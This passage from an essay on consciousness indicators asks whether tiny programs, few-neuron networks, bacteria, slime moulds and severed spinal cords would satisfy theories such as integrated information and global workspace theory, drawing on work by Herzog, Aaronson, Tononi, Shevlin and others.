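This reply is more convincing for some features than for others. A program that simulates adding two numbers really does add them, just as the Mario player really finds a route and the Hero really stores information about its surroundings. If planning and memory are indicators, these programs have them. Injury is more like the storm, because overlapping pixels damage no tissue and the player can restart the level. Functionalists and their critics disagree about whether consciousness is more like addition or more like a storm, so assuming that it is like a storm does not settle the question.

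The reply would be more useful if it specified what a real nociceptor or goal has that the coded one lacks. The table compares four possible answers. It includes an imaginary robot that has heat sensors but runs the Hero's code.

| Proposed requirement | Hero | Robot | *E. coli* | Severed spinal cord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It responds to something physical | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It uses nerve cells | No | No | No | Yes |
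| It is alive | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It affects learning and later choices as pain does | No | No | No | Partly |

A requirement that the stimulus be physical is too easy to meet. A smoke alarm meets it, as does every biological system described so far. The Hero would meet it too if someone connected the same code to a heat sensor, but few people who thought the Hero felt nothing would then change their minds.

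Requiring nerve cells for consciousness excludes the programs, bacteria and slime moulds, but not the gut or the severed spinal cord. Anyone who proposes this requirement also has to explain why the material matters. A nociceptor in a rat's foot and a touch-sensitive pixel can both start a withdrawal, and it is unclear why only the nerve cell should count towards consciousness.

Requiring that a conscious system be alive gives a more natural account of goals. A bacterium that finds no food eventually starves, whereas the Hero's goal matters only to the person who wrote or plays the game. The bacterium's behaviour evolved because it helped earlier bacteria survive. This difference is real, and it excludes every program in this section. But bacteria and slime moulds are alive, and so are the cells of the gut and the severed spinal cord. Anyone who dismisses the Hero because it isn't alive still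 has to explain why a bacterium's avoidance of harmful chemicals isn't evidence of feeling.

The last requirement concerns pain's effects. In people, pain holds attention, teaches them what to avoid and competes with their other aims. The Hero's signal only starts one movement. A bacterium's response to a repellent also lacks most of these effects. The severed cord is a harder case, because a shock can train the leg and leave the cord more sensitive for a day or more. But nothing suggests that the shock holds the cord's attention or competes with other aims.

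This seems the best of the four answers, because it explains what both the simple programs and the simple organisms lack. But a programmer could in principle write code that has all these effects, and someone who relies on this answer could not then dismiss the program as a mere simulation. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) gives a computational account of how pain regulates behaviour and raises doubts that a system could do the same without suffering.

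## Very small networks that meet theories of consciousness

Someone who finds the Hero's features superficial can turn to a scientific theory of consciousness, which specifies a mechanism inside the system. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argued in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that, for many of these theories, a handful of model neurons is enough to build the mechanism. Either such a network is conscious, in which case consciousness is far more common than most people think, or the mechanism is not sufficient for consciousness and the theory is incomplete.

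In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) put the size of these networks at fewer than ten neurons. They used the argument from small networks as one of four tests of 13 theories.

### Three minimal builds

Two neurons that excite each other are enough for the feedback loop that recurrent processing theory requires. Suppose light makes neuron A fire, and A makes neuron B fire. B, the later stage, then makes A, the earlier stage, fire again, and the activity continues after the light has gone.

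A global workspace, which shares information among specialised systems, or modules, takes a few more. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, describe a version with five neurons:

1. Two sensory neurons respond to different inputs and serve as perceptual modules.
2. Both send signals to a neuron that controls what enters the workspace.
3. A second workspace neuron processes what has entered.
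4. This neuron broadcasts the result to a neuron that moves a robotic limb, and back to the two sensory neurons.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this network comes close to meeting the theory's conditions and might fully meet them with a few more neurons. One weak point is the competition to enter the workspace, because a single neuron can do little selection. Herzog and colleagues had already described a network with better selection, in which three neurons compete for control, three others supply their inputs, and a seventh can regulate how good a match has to be.

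According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state. The simplest version has one neuron that detects light and another that responds to the first. Doerig and colleagues point out that if this is all a "higher-order thought" requires, any two-stage computer program is conscious. A higher-order theorist can object that the second neuron may only represent the light indirectly. A slightly larger program could avoid this problem by checking whether its light sensor is reliable and storing the result, since that result is about the sensor, not the light.

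Other proposed mechanisms are just as easy to build:

| Proposed mechanism | Minimal version | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Two neurons that excite each other | 2 |
| A loop between perception and action | A thermostat, with a temperature sensor and a heater switch | 2 |
| Synchronised firing | Three connected neurons that fire together | 3 |
| Global workspace | Two sensory, two workspace and one action neuron | 5 |
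| Competition that settles into a stable state | Three inputs, three competitors and one regulator | 7 |
| Complex connectivity | Three loosely connected clusters of three | 9 |

A theorist can deny that a very small network meets a theory by reading the theory more strictly. If a higher-order thought has to be like an ordinary human thought, two neurons cannot have one. The theorist then has to explain which features of human thinking are essential, and so which animals or machines have something equivalent. Doerig and colleagues suspect that several theories cannot both exclude very small networks and provide a way to judge other systems, because a mechanism precise enough to look for in other systems is usually simple enough to build from a few parts.

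### Looking for a missing ingredient

Herzog and colleagues considered several features that a theorist might add. One is attention, but a model can include it with an input from a second small group of neurons. Another is cognition, but a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people do, presumably without experience, and people can perform some cognitive tasks unconsciously.

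Size alone does not help either. If three neurons in a row, each connected only to its neighbours, are not conscious, there is no obvious reason why ten billion connected in the same way should be. The comparison between the gut and a honeybee's brain led to the same conclusion.

Complexity is more promising, because it concerns organisation. In 1998 Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed measuring it by looking for a group of neurons that has many possible states and is only loosely connected to the rest of the network. Herzog and colleagues designed a network to score highly on this measure, with nine neurons in three weakly linked clusters of three. Each neuron's state is a string of bits, and the neurons in a cluster adopt the majority value of each bit in turn. The first bit takes 100 milliseconds, the second 50, and each later bit half as long as the one before, so the whole process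 takes under 200 milliseconds however many bits there are. With ten bits, a cluster has 1,024 possible shared states.

This is the least convincing of the constructions because much of the complexity has moved inside the neurons. The network has few neurons, but each must store as many bits as the designer chooses and vote on them ever faster. It still shows that counting neurons is a poor way to judge how simple a system is.

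Herzog and colleagues accept that recurrence, attention and complexity probably matter for consciousness, but think they are necessary parts of a sufficient condition that nobody has yet completed. A theorist may complete it with one more ingredient, but Doerig and colleagues note that this ingredient might then explain more about consciousness than the original mechanism. If recurrence is necessary but two neurons can have it, its absence from a system would be strong evidence against consciousness, and its presence would be weak evidence in favour.

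### Accepting that small networks are conscious

Some theorists accept the result. Victor Lamme, who developed recurrent processing theory, has suggested that small recurrent networks may have a vanishingly small amount of consciousness. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) also counts small networks as conscious, but only if they predict their inputs, bind features together, estimate future rewards and learn how to act. These conditions exclude the two-neuron loop and apparently every other network in the table.

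A theory that counts very small networks as conscious also has to explain which parts of a human brain have experiences and why a person is aware of only one set of them. Herzog and colleagues imagine connecting two conscious networks of three neurons each. The result might be one consciousness, two that remain separate, or several new ones formed by different groups of neurons. A human brain contains an enormous number of small loops and workspaces, yet a person seems to have only one stream of experience.

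Doerig and colleagues add that the immune system, and the nervous system that regulates the internal organs, can be described as broadcasting information through a workspace. This depends on a loose reading of "workspace", since the gut, for example, has no obvious place where its information comes together.

### How integrated information theory measures consciousness

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Tononi first proposed in 2004, starts from properties that every experience supposedly has, such as being unified, and derives from them what a conscious physical system must be like. The main requirement is that the system's parts affect one another so much that it cannot be divided without losing something. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this. According to the theory, a system with a higher Φ is more conscious, and where systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ has an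 experience.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a simplified definition of Φ, based on an earlier version of the theory. Divide the system into parts A and B. Hold B's present state fixed, set A's at random, and measure how uncertain B's next state becomes. Call this EI(A→B), the effective information from A to B. Then do the same in the other direction and add the results:

$$\Phi(A,B) = EI(A \to B) + EI(B \to A)$$

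If two switches, A and B, each copy the other's last position, setting A at random makes B's next position completely uncertain, which is one bit of information. Setting B at random does the same to A, so Φ is 2 bits. If each switch instead copies its own last position, neither affects the other and Φ is zero. A larger system can be divided in many ways, and its Φ is the value at its weakest division, after an adjustment for the size of the parts. Current versions of the theory require influence to run both ways, so a feed-forward network, in which signals never return to an earlier part, has a Φ of zero.

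IIT implies that two neurons connected in both directions are conscious, and its supporters accept this. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch write that some very simple systems may have a little consciousness. They deny that everything is conscious, because in their view a heap of sand, a group of people or a feed-forward network is not conscious as a whole.

### Aaronson's objection and Tononi's reply

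In his 2014 essay *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, Aaronson objected that a system doing something very simple could have a higher Φ than a human brain, with no upper limit. He did not mind a thermostat being slightly conscious.

Aaronson's main example multiplies a list of *n* numbers by a fixed table of numbers. The table makes every group of outputs depend as much as possible on every group of inputs, so the system has no weak point where it could be divided. With a small change to the table that gives Φ a definite value, Φ is half of all the information in the system. If *n* were about a hundred trillion, Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for the human brain. DVD players use closely related calculations to correct errors caused by scratches. Aaronson argued that other error-correcting codes give a similar result even when each component connects to only a few others,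 as in a physical circuit.

Tononi replied that such systems would be conscious, and added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates is conscious. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The grid's Φ grows roughly with the square root of the number of gates. A million gates form a square with a thousand on each side, so a cut down the middle breaks about a thousand connections. The same gates in a single line would have a tiny Φ, because one cut anywhere splits the line in two.

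In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson quotes and answers the main parts of Tononi's defence. Tononi argued that common sense is a poor guide, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson answered that we have to start from clear cases to know what a word means. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, he argued, we would conclude that the thermometer does not measure temperature.

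Tononi also cited evidence from the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, over four times as many as the cortex. Removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness, and IIT can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another. But Aaronson asked how Tononi could know that the cerebellum itself has no experience. The same question applies to von Haller's argument about crushed spinal cords. If Tononi can assume that the cerebellum is non-conscious when this supports IIT, he needs a reason not to assume the same about the grid.

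Removing parts of the brain shows which ones contribute to the experience that people report, and IIT correctly distinguishes the cortex from the cerebellum in this respect. No comparable evidence exists for a grid. The evidence from the cerebellum therefore supports IIT as an account of the human brain, but gives much less support to its conclusions about circuits.

Tononi's last argument was about looking at a blank wall. The wall seems empty, but we are aware of a great many places on it and of how they are arranged. He argued that something physical must produce these spatial relations, and that a grid has the right structure to do it. Aaronson replied that a rope also seems to have places arranged in order, yet the theory gives a line of gates almost no Φ. The wall argument might help to explain why grid-like parts of the brain give us a sense of space, but it is much weaker evidence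 that a grid by itself has any experience.

### Two tollbooths with different verdicts

In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) designed two circuits that do the same job, though only one is conscious according to IIT. Each circuit controls a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. Each has three memory units that hold a 0 or a 1, which gives exactly the eight states the job requires. The circuits differ only in which pattern of 0s and 1s represents which number of quarters.

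| Quarters so far | Circuit with feedback | Circuit without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

The eighth quarter returns either circuit to 000, and the barrier lifts. In the circuit without feedback, the first digit changes with every quarter. The second changes only when the first is 1, and the third only when the first two are both 1. No digit depends on one to its right, so signals travel one way and Φ is zero.

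In the other circuit, the first and third digits affect each other. The patterns 010 and 011 differ only in the third digit, but the next quarter changes the first digit to 1 in one case and leaves it at 0 in the other. Similarly, 001 and 101 differ only in the first digit, and this determines whether the third digit stays at 1. Hanson and Walker calculated that Φ for this circuit is above zero in all eight states. IIT therefore implies that one tollbooth is slightly conscious and the other is not conscious.

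Hanson and Walker conclude that IIT is either false or unfalsifiable. If researchers judge consciousness by what a system does, the tollbooths should receive the same verdict, and IIT is false. If they judge it by the wiring, they are checking the theory against its own prediction, so it cannot fail. Doerig and colleagues argue more generally that no experiment could support a theory that requires a particular wiring, because a feed-forward network can imitate the inputs and outputs of any recurrent one.

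Supporters of IIT reply that researchers have evidence besides behaviour, namely their own experience and that of other healthy adults. *When philosophical nuance matters* recommends testing theories only on humans for now, and giving priority to first-person and brain-based evidence. This is a reasonable way to choose between theories of human consciousness, but it leaves no way to check whether the chosen theory is right about a tollbooth.

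If IIT is right, no behavioural indicator can distinguish the two tollbooths, since they behave identically. Behaviour would be evidence of consciousness only in systems where it tends to occur with the right wiring. Evolved animals may be such systems. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) describes simulations in which small artificial agents evolved higher integrated information over the generations when their environment was complex enough. Computers may not be such systems, because a small model of a standard computer had a very different causal structure from the system it was simulating. On this theory, rewriting the Hero's code to make it more animal-like would do little to make it conscious, because consciousness depends on how the parts of the computer affect one another.

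### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reply

Most theorists who think that consciousness depends on information processing reject IIT and do not want to call five neurons conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend global workspace theory against what they call the "small model objection". They first note that almost every theory of this type faces the objection, because scientists prefer simple theories and a simple system can easily satisfy a simple theory.

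They then treat the objection as a claim that consciousness has some further requirement that small networks lack. Anyone proposing such a requirement should show that it is plausible, that consciousness science gives some reason to believe in it, and that the system in question lacks it. They consider representing things, thinking, acting as an agent and having a point of view, which Peter Godfrey-Smith explains partly as distinguishing changes one causes from changes that come from outside. A five-neuron network plausibly cannot think or act as an agent, but a language agent, a program that uses a large language model to form plans and act on them, arguably can. They conclude that the small model objection does not rule out consciousness in language agents.

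Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right to demand specifics in their reply, but some of their candidates rule out fewer systems than they suggest. They say a language agent could acquire a point of view by keeping a list of the changes its actions have caused. With a few more lines of code, the Hero could keep such a list too. If that is enough for a point of view, small programs can have one. If something richer is necessary, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would have to show that a language agent has it.

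They also discuss an objection close to Browning and Veit's, that a theory of which information is conscious within a person might not explain which systems are conscious at all. Everyone in the original experiments had a body, a developed brain and much else besides a workspace. None of these varied, so the experiments could not show whether any of them is part of X.

### The specificity problem

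In *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem*, Shevlin (2021) names the difficulty behind these disputes, which is deciding how precisely to specify a theory's requirements before applying it to an animal or a machine. Researchers describe a theory's mechanism as it occurs in humans, and no other system is likely to have exactly the same one. A workspace, for example, might need only to share information widely, or it might also need human-like memory and planning.

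*The specificity problem* (2022), a blog post on Shevlin's paper, describes four responses:

- **Conservatism** requires most of the human mechanism, so perhaps only humans and a few other species are conscious.
- **Liberalism** accepts any system that fits the general description. Computers that keep their clocks in step over a network share information globally, so they would count.
- **Incrementalism** treats consciousness as a matter of degree, which conflicts with the intuition that a system either has some experience or has none.
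- **Rejectionism**, which Peter Carruthers defends, denies that there is a fact of the matter about whether other animals are conscious.

Jonathan Birch describes a similar problem in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*. We have good evidence that a healthy human brain with an intact workspace is sufficient for consciousness, but no other animal has a human brain. Workspace theory does not specify how far we can relax that condition. A less demanding theory would apply to more animals, but the human evidence for it would be more open to dispute.

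Shevlin recommends starting with behaviour and other indicators that need little theory, then examining the promising systems for the mechanisms that theories describe. His example in the blog post is the lancelet, a small fish-like animal that most people assume is not conscious. If it unexpectedly passed some behavioural tests, researchers would look for something like a workspace in its nervous system. If they used the same method on the slime mould, they would start with the trade-offs it makes and then examine its tubes, where they would find changes in stiffness and flow but nothing much like a workspace. The lancelet would be harder to judge, because its nervous system might contain something that only slightly resembles a workspace, and researchers would again have to decide how finely to describe one.

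### What toy models can and cannot test

Larissa Albantakis, who has helped develop IIT, calls these small networks "toy models" and compares them with the simplified models that physicists use. One such model represents a magnet as a lattice of points, each either up or down, and still reproduces the sudden loss of magnetism at high temperature. Physicists can check that model against a real magnet, but nobody can check whether a toy network is conscious, so the network can't be used to confirm or refute a theory's conclusion about it.

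Toy models can still show whether a theory is precise enough to classify a system as conscious or not. IIT's supporters usually work with three to six on-off units, partly because the calculations become impossible for large systems. These networks led them to predict that changing the connections between certain neurons should change an experience even if the neurons' activity stays the same. Researchers can test this prediction in people.

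Workspace theory does less well. Albantakis finds nothing in the theory to determine whether one or both workspaces are conscious when a small one sits inside a larger one. It is also unclear whether a giant table listing the right output for every input would count as having a workspace. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues published a simple simulation of a workspace in 1998 and said that it was not an exhaustive description of a conscious workspace, but there is still no agreed list of what it lacked.

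Albantakis objects to theorists who add a minimum size, or a requirement that the system be biological, merely to avoid an awkward result. She argues that any complete theory must imply that some simplest possible system is conscious. This seems right for a theory that aims to cover every system, as IIT does. A theory that only aims to explain why people see one thing and miss another can succeed without this implication, though it then provides much weaker indicators for slime moulds and machines. Her argument also doesn't establish whether the simplest conscious system would have, say, five neurons or five million.

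### Small programs and the Butlin list

Butlin, Long and colleagues left IIT out of their 14 indicators because they assumed, as a working hypothesis, that the right computations are enough for consciousness. They included recurrent processing by treating recurrence as a feature of the algorithm rather than of the hardware's wiring.

Small systems can meet many of the indicators on a loose reading:

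| Indicator, in brief | A small system that arguably meets it |
|---|---|
| Recurrence in processing inputs | A program that feeds each result back into its next step |
| Specialised modules that work in parallel | The two sensory neurons in the five-neuron workspace |
| A workspace with limited capacity and selective attention | The same workspace with the seven-neuron competition added |
| Broadcast to all modules | The five-neuron workspace |
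| Monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise | A program that compares two sensors and flags disagreement |
| Predictive coding | A program that predicts each reading and passes on only the error |
| Learning from feedback to pursue goals | A short program that learns noughts and crosses by trial and error |
| A model of how outputs affect inputs | The Hero's search, which predicts how Worms will respond to its moves |

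The remaining indicators are harder to meet. For example, one requires a system to represent and control its own attention, and another requires attention that lets the system consult different modules in turn to carry out a complex task. The Hero does neither. But ordinary programs have had some features of a workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention CMattie, a 1990s program based on workspace theory that scheduled university seminars by reading and sending messages.

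Butlin and colleagues treat a system as a better candidate for consciousness the more of these features it has, but they do not say that having one makes it conscious. A 2025 paper by Butlin, Long and a partly different group presents the indicators as evidence for adjusting the estimated probability that a system is conscious. Butlin and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to say how closely a system must resemble a human one. Albantakis thinks minimal systems therefore fall into a grey zone, where the list of indicators cannot settle whether they have any experience.

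The list is most useful for comparing systems that have the features in a substantial form. A programmer trying to satisfy its wording could probably implement most of the features in the table in a few hundred lines of code. If systems were ranked by the number of features they have, that program might then place above a far more capable AI system that has no workspace.

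## Are these systems really non-conscious?

The severed spinal cord, the gut's nervous system, slime moulds, bacteria and short programs are false positives only if they have no experience. Most people assume they have none but rarely say why. The reasons differ between systems, and some are much weaker than others.

### What people with severed spinal cords report

Unlike Pflüger's frogs, people with severed spinal cords can describe what they feel. *The Doctrine of the Reflex-Function, in Its Relations to Physiology*, a nineteenth-century review, treats their reports as the most decisive evidence that reflexes do not need sensation. Slight irritation of such a patient's legs could set off vigorous movements that the patient did not feel. The physician William Alison accepted these facts but not Marshall Hall's conclusion that sensation plays no part in the reflexes of healthy people. He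 thought that signals in the injured body might imitate changes that sensation accompanies in a healthy one.

Later observations agree with the early ones. *Self-Sustained Motor Activity Triggered by Interlimb Reflexes in Chronic Spinal Cord Injury* describes a 39-year-old woman who had injured her neck in a car accident 20 years earlier. She had no sensation below the injury, yet her trunk and abdomen went into involuntary spasms. *Reflex Conditions in Gross Injuries of the Spinal Cord* reports that in some patients, scratching the sole of the foot makes the leg bend, the bladder empty and sweat pour out. Scratching anywhere below the injury produces much the same "mass-reflex", so it is far less precise than the frog's wiping.

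Painful heat has a similar effect. *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes* reports an experiment that aimed laser pulses at the feet and legs of 15 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without. The injured group had more frequent and stronger withdrawal reflexes. This suggests that losing contact with the brain can make the spinal cord react more to harm. Some of the injuries were incomplete, so the result does not show what a fully isolated cord would do.

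None of this shows whether the cord feels anything. *Management of Acute Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury* explains that doctors call an injury complete when the patient has no movement or sensation below it, including in the lowest segments of the cord. They test for sensation largely by asking the patient, so almost by definition, people with complete injuries report no feeling below the injury. The report comes from the brain, which receives nothing from below the injury, so the patient would be equally likely to say she felt nothing whether or not the cord felt the scratch, which gives her report a likelihood ratio of one.

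Movements after brain death cannot settle the matter either, because the person cannot report whether they feel anything. *Spinal-generated movement disorders* mentions more than 40 types of these movements, including a shoulder movement in response to a pinched finger.

Research on the brain gives better grounds for denying that the spinal cord has experience. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cell consciousness* that injuries to certain brain regions can profoundly alter or end consciousness, and that electrical stimulation of these regions can produce sensations. Like the evidence from the cerebellum, these findings show only which tissue a person's reportable experience depends on. To conclude that the cord has no experience of its own, we also have to assume that all experience needs similarly organised tissue, which is plausible but untested.

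### Theory, simplicity and intuition

Nobody can ask a gut, a cell or a program what it feels. People conclude that these systems have no experience because a theory implies it, because they are simple, or because it seems obvious.

| System | Theory | Simplicity | Intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut | No known workspace, but many feedback loops | Weak, since it has about 168 million neurons | Fairly strong, though few people have thought about it |
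| Slime mould | No neurons and no known workspace | Moderate, since flow and stiffness explain much of its behaviour | Less firm, because it seems to choose |
| *E. coli* | No neurons and no known workspace | Strong for chemotaxis, weaker for the whole cell | Strong, though some biologists disagree |
| my_pain | Recurrence on a very loose reading, since each total feeds into the next | Very strong | Very strong |

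Robinson and colleagues write that all the standard theories limit consciousness to multicellular organisms with neurons and a sufficiently complex brain. But they contradict this in their own summary, which says that under integrated information theory, even simple non-living systems have some consciousness. Other theories exclude small systems only on a strict reading of their requirements.

Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules point out another weakness in arguments from theory in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. A brain feature that accompanies people's reports of experience is only a correlate of consciousness in people who can report, and does not explain why anything is conscious. They use this distinction against those who find a feedback loop in a small system and call the system conscious. The distinction also weakens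 arguments that a system is not conscious. If workspace theory only predicts when people will report seeing something, the gut's lack of a workspace does not show that the gut has no experience.

The argument from simplicity is strongest for programs and bacteria. Robinson and colleagues note that a few reactions and fairly simple equations account for everything a bacterium does when it steers, and conclude that this leaves no place for consciousness. That conclusion is too strong, since brains have mechanisms too. A more modest conclusion is that we can explain what the bacterium does without mentioning experience. This removes a reason to believe that the bacterium has experiences, but doesn't prove that it has none. It also applies only to the behaviour the equations cover, and *E. coli* does much more than steer.

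Intuition is the least reliable of the three. Muehlhauser watched a video of a crab tearing off its own claw. The crab looked "nonchalant", so he first thought it could not be conscious, or it would be writhing in agony. Then he realised that a crab in agony might look just like this. He also suspects that a roughly human face makes us more willing to attribute experience, although few people would defend this as a criterion. The gut has no face and nobody watches it work, so the same bias could make us too confident that it feels nothing. Our intuition about my_pain is more trustworthy because we can read the whole program before judging it.

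### The claim that all cells are sentient

A small group of scientists denies that any living system in this debate is non-conscious. In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) argue that all living organisms are conscious and that nothing else is. CBC stands for the cellular basis of consciousness, a theory that the psychologist Arthur Reber developed with the plant cell biologist František Baluška and others.

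Reber and colleagues' best argument is about how consciousness began. Most researchers start with the human mind and look for the point in the tree of life where the resemblance ends. If they decide that birds, for example, were the first conscious animals, they have to explain how birds came to have experiences when their immediate ancestors had none. Reber's group calls this the "Emergentist's Dilemma" and thinks nobody has solved it, because nobody has shown what neurons do to create experience that other cells cannot. The group finds it simpler to suppose that the first cells were sentient and that all later life inherited sentience.

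This is a fair challenge to anyone who dismisses a slime mould merely because it has no neurons. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, which concerns the ethics of reviving dead brains, also calls that reason "not entirely convincing". But it calls cellular consciousness the most speculative of the three alternative theories it examines.

Reber and colleagues admit that they face a similar dilemma, since the first cell came from chemicals that felt nothing. They suspect that the answer involves the cell's membrane, receptors and internal skeleton working together. Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021) discuss some of these structures in more detail in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*. The structures help to explain how a cell detects and responds to things, but why this should feel like anything is as mysterious as it is for neurons,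 so the theory moves the problem back to the origin of life without solving it.

*Neurobiological emergentism* answers the dilemma differently, proposing that single cells evolved the ability to sense their surroundings early, without feeling anything, and that sentience emerged later in animals with nervous systems. Reber and colleagues reply that even dramatic new abilities such as flight had precursors in ancient microbes. But those microbes could not fly, so microbes with precursors of sentience need not feel anything.

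The most serious objection is that Reber and colleagues deliberately treat "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms, which lets evidence that bacteria store information count as evidence that they feel, without any argument linking the two. Robinson and colleagues reply that a system can process information, learn and remember without experiencing anything. *Debunking a myth* adds that supporters of the theory assume a cell must be either robotic or conscious, when ordinary cell physiology is flexible enough to produce complex behaviour without consciousness.

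Some of the evidence is also doubtful. Reber and colleagues list associative learning among the abilities of bacteria, but Robinson and colleagues find no convincing case of it. They also note that most bacterial sensing pathways work separately, without a common decision-making process.

Plants respond to anaesthetics, but whether this suggests they feel pain is also disputed. Reber and colleagues ask why a species that feels no pain would be sensitive to compounds that block it. Robinson and colleagues answer that anaesthetics act on ion channels and other parts that plant and animal cells share. Plants make some of these drugs, such as cocaine, but keep them in sealed compartments and release them only when a cell breaks open, which deters animals from eating more. A response to anaesthetics is therefore poor evidence of pain unless researchers also know what the drug interrupts.

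Robinson and colleagues repeat a common but weaker objection to the theory, that unconscious reflexes would be impossible if every nerve cell were conscious. That would follow only if a person shared her cells' experiences, and a neuron might feel something that she doesn't.

Likewise, even if every cell in a severed spinal cord is sentient, the cord as a whole may not feel the shock to the leg. Reber and colleagues describe the human mind as an aggregate of many cells' consciousness, but they have not worked out how cells unite into one mind. Their theory therefore leaves open whether the cells of a spinal cord or a gut do so too.

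In *New studies suggest consciousness exists in organisms without brains*, an essay for general readers, the philosopher of science Natalie Lawrence argues that an organism needs a changing inner experience to succeed at living. A reader, Shubham Sharma, objected in a comment that without a structural criterion, nobody can say why a slime mould has an inner life and a hurricane does not. Sharma also pointed out that Reber had excluded plants and fungi in 2016 because their cell walls are rigid.

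### Rudimentary consciousness in slime moulds

Vallverdú and colleagues make a narrower claim than Reber. They deny both that consciousness exists everywhere and that it depends on neurons. They define consciousness as a higher level of information processing, in which one part of a system regulates another. In their view, a slime mould evaluates what it encounters, whereas a thermostat responds automatically. The slime mould's "proto-consciousness" would emerge from many responses working together and be more than their sum.

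They put most weight on the separation between a regulator and what it regulates, and they find this separation in *E. coli* too. It lets a cell respond to a chemical as a signal, whether or not the cell is using the chemical as food. It also lets mutant bacteria swim towards a sugar they cannot digest. A regulator can therefore respond to something without evaluating whether it is good for the cell.

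Their definition is also easy to satisfy. In some heating systems, one controller keeps a room at 20 degrees and another lowers the target at night. One part regulates another, yet hardly anyone thinks such a system has experiences. Vallverdú and colleagues could require richer regulation, which a slime mould certainly has, but they would then have to explain why the added richness produces experience. They also appeal to Morgan's Canon, the rule that we should not explain behaviour by a higher mental ability when a lower one is enough. If softening tubes and shifting flows explain the slime mould's choices, the rule counts against their claim.

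### Experience that a person cannot report

Even a human might have experiences that she cannot report. The philosopher Derek Shiller explores this possibility in *Hidden Qualia*. Qualia are what experiences are like, such as the hurt of a stubbed toe, and Shiller calls them hidden if a person cannot form beliefs about them through introspection. Hidden qualia would still be part of what it is like to be her, and could be as vivid as any others.

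Shiller gives several arguments that this is possible. In one, a listener at an interesting lecture may experience the hum of an air conditioner without noticing it, although she could notice it with a little effort. Other experiences might take more effort to notice, and he sees no natural limit to how much they could take. Another argument concerns animals. Many philosophers think that most animals feel things but cannot form beliefs about their own experiences. If so, all of those animals' qualia are hidden.

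To argue that people actually have hidden qualia, he compares introspection with eyesight. Our ancestors had no need to see ultraviolet light, so we cannot see it. They also had little need to know about everything they experienced. He then lists five possible kinds of hidden qualia:

- **Remote qualia**, in parts of the brain such as the cerebellum that work largely apart from the cortex.
- **Duplicate qualia**, if both hemispheres produce nearly the same experience.
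- **Static**, from the random firing of neurons.
- **Sleep qualia**, in deep sleep that leaves no memory.
- **Constant qualia**, which never change and so never attract attention.

Shiller suggests that even if each kind is fairly unlikely, at least one of them may well exist. If each had a 10% chance and the five were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

However, the five kinds are not fully independent, because they all fail if experience cannot occur without introspection. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Derek Shiller* (2017), Shiller himself raises this possibility, suggesting that information might become conscious only when attention connects it to the brain's model of itself. He concludes only that we should not rule out hidden qualia.

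It is hard to find evidence against the existence of experiences that introspection does not reach. Someone looking at a grid of grey dots should check every dot before denying that any is a particular shade, but she cannot make a similar check for these experiences. Introspection alone therefore cannot justify our confidence that the gut contributes nothing to what we feel beyond the signals it sends to the brain.

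### Many conscious subsystems in one brain

Hidden qualia would belong to the person. Fischer and his co-authors consider a different possibility, that parts of a brain have experiences of their own which the person does not share. They set out the argument before criticising it:

1. Some parts of the brain would be conscious if they worked in isolation.
2. A part that would be conscious in isolation is also conscious inside a larger conscious system.
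3. So some parts of the brain are conscious.

Supporters of the first premise note that many parts of a human brain are at least as complex as an insect's brain, which may be conscious. They add that information can be broadcast within one part of the brain as well as throughout it. For the second premise, Fischer and his co-authors use a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, in which everyone in China gets a radio and plays the part of a brain cell, so that together they carry out all your brain's processing for an hour. If the right processing is enough for consciousness, the group as a whole has a mind like yours, and the people in it are still conscious.

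Rejecting the second premise has an awkward consequence. Some theories, including integrated information theory, hold that one conscious system cannot contain another. On these theories, a spinal cord that has no experience inside an intact animal might become conscious as soon as a surgeon cut it off from the brain.

Fischer and his co-authors show why even a small probability might matter to someone who wants to reduce suffering. A human brain has about 400 times as many neurons as a chicken's. Suppose that, if both premises are true, it also contains 400 times as many conscious subjects. If each premise has a 20% chance, the expected ratio is

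$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 400 + 0.96 \times 1 \approx 17$$

They think the premises are less probable than this, and recommend against acting on the hypothesis for now. Functionalists hold that a state is conscious because of how it relates to inputs, outputs and other states, so part of a human brain would not be conscious just because it has as many neurons as a fly. A patch of human cortex evolved to do one part of a larger job, rather than to keep an animal alive as a fly's brain did. Some abilities that consciousness may need, such as selective attention, also act as bottlenecks, and a brain may have very few of them.

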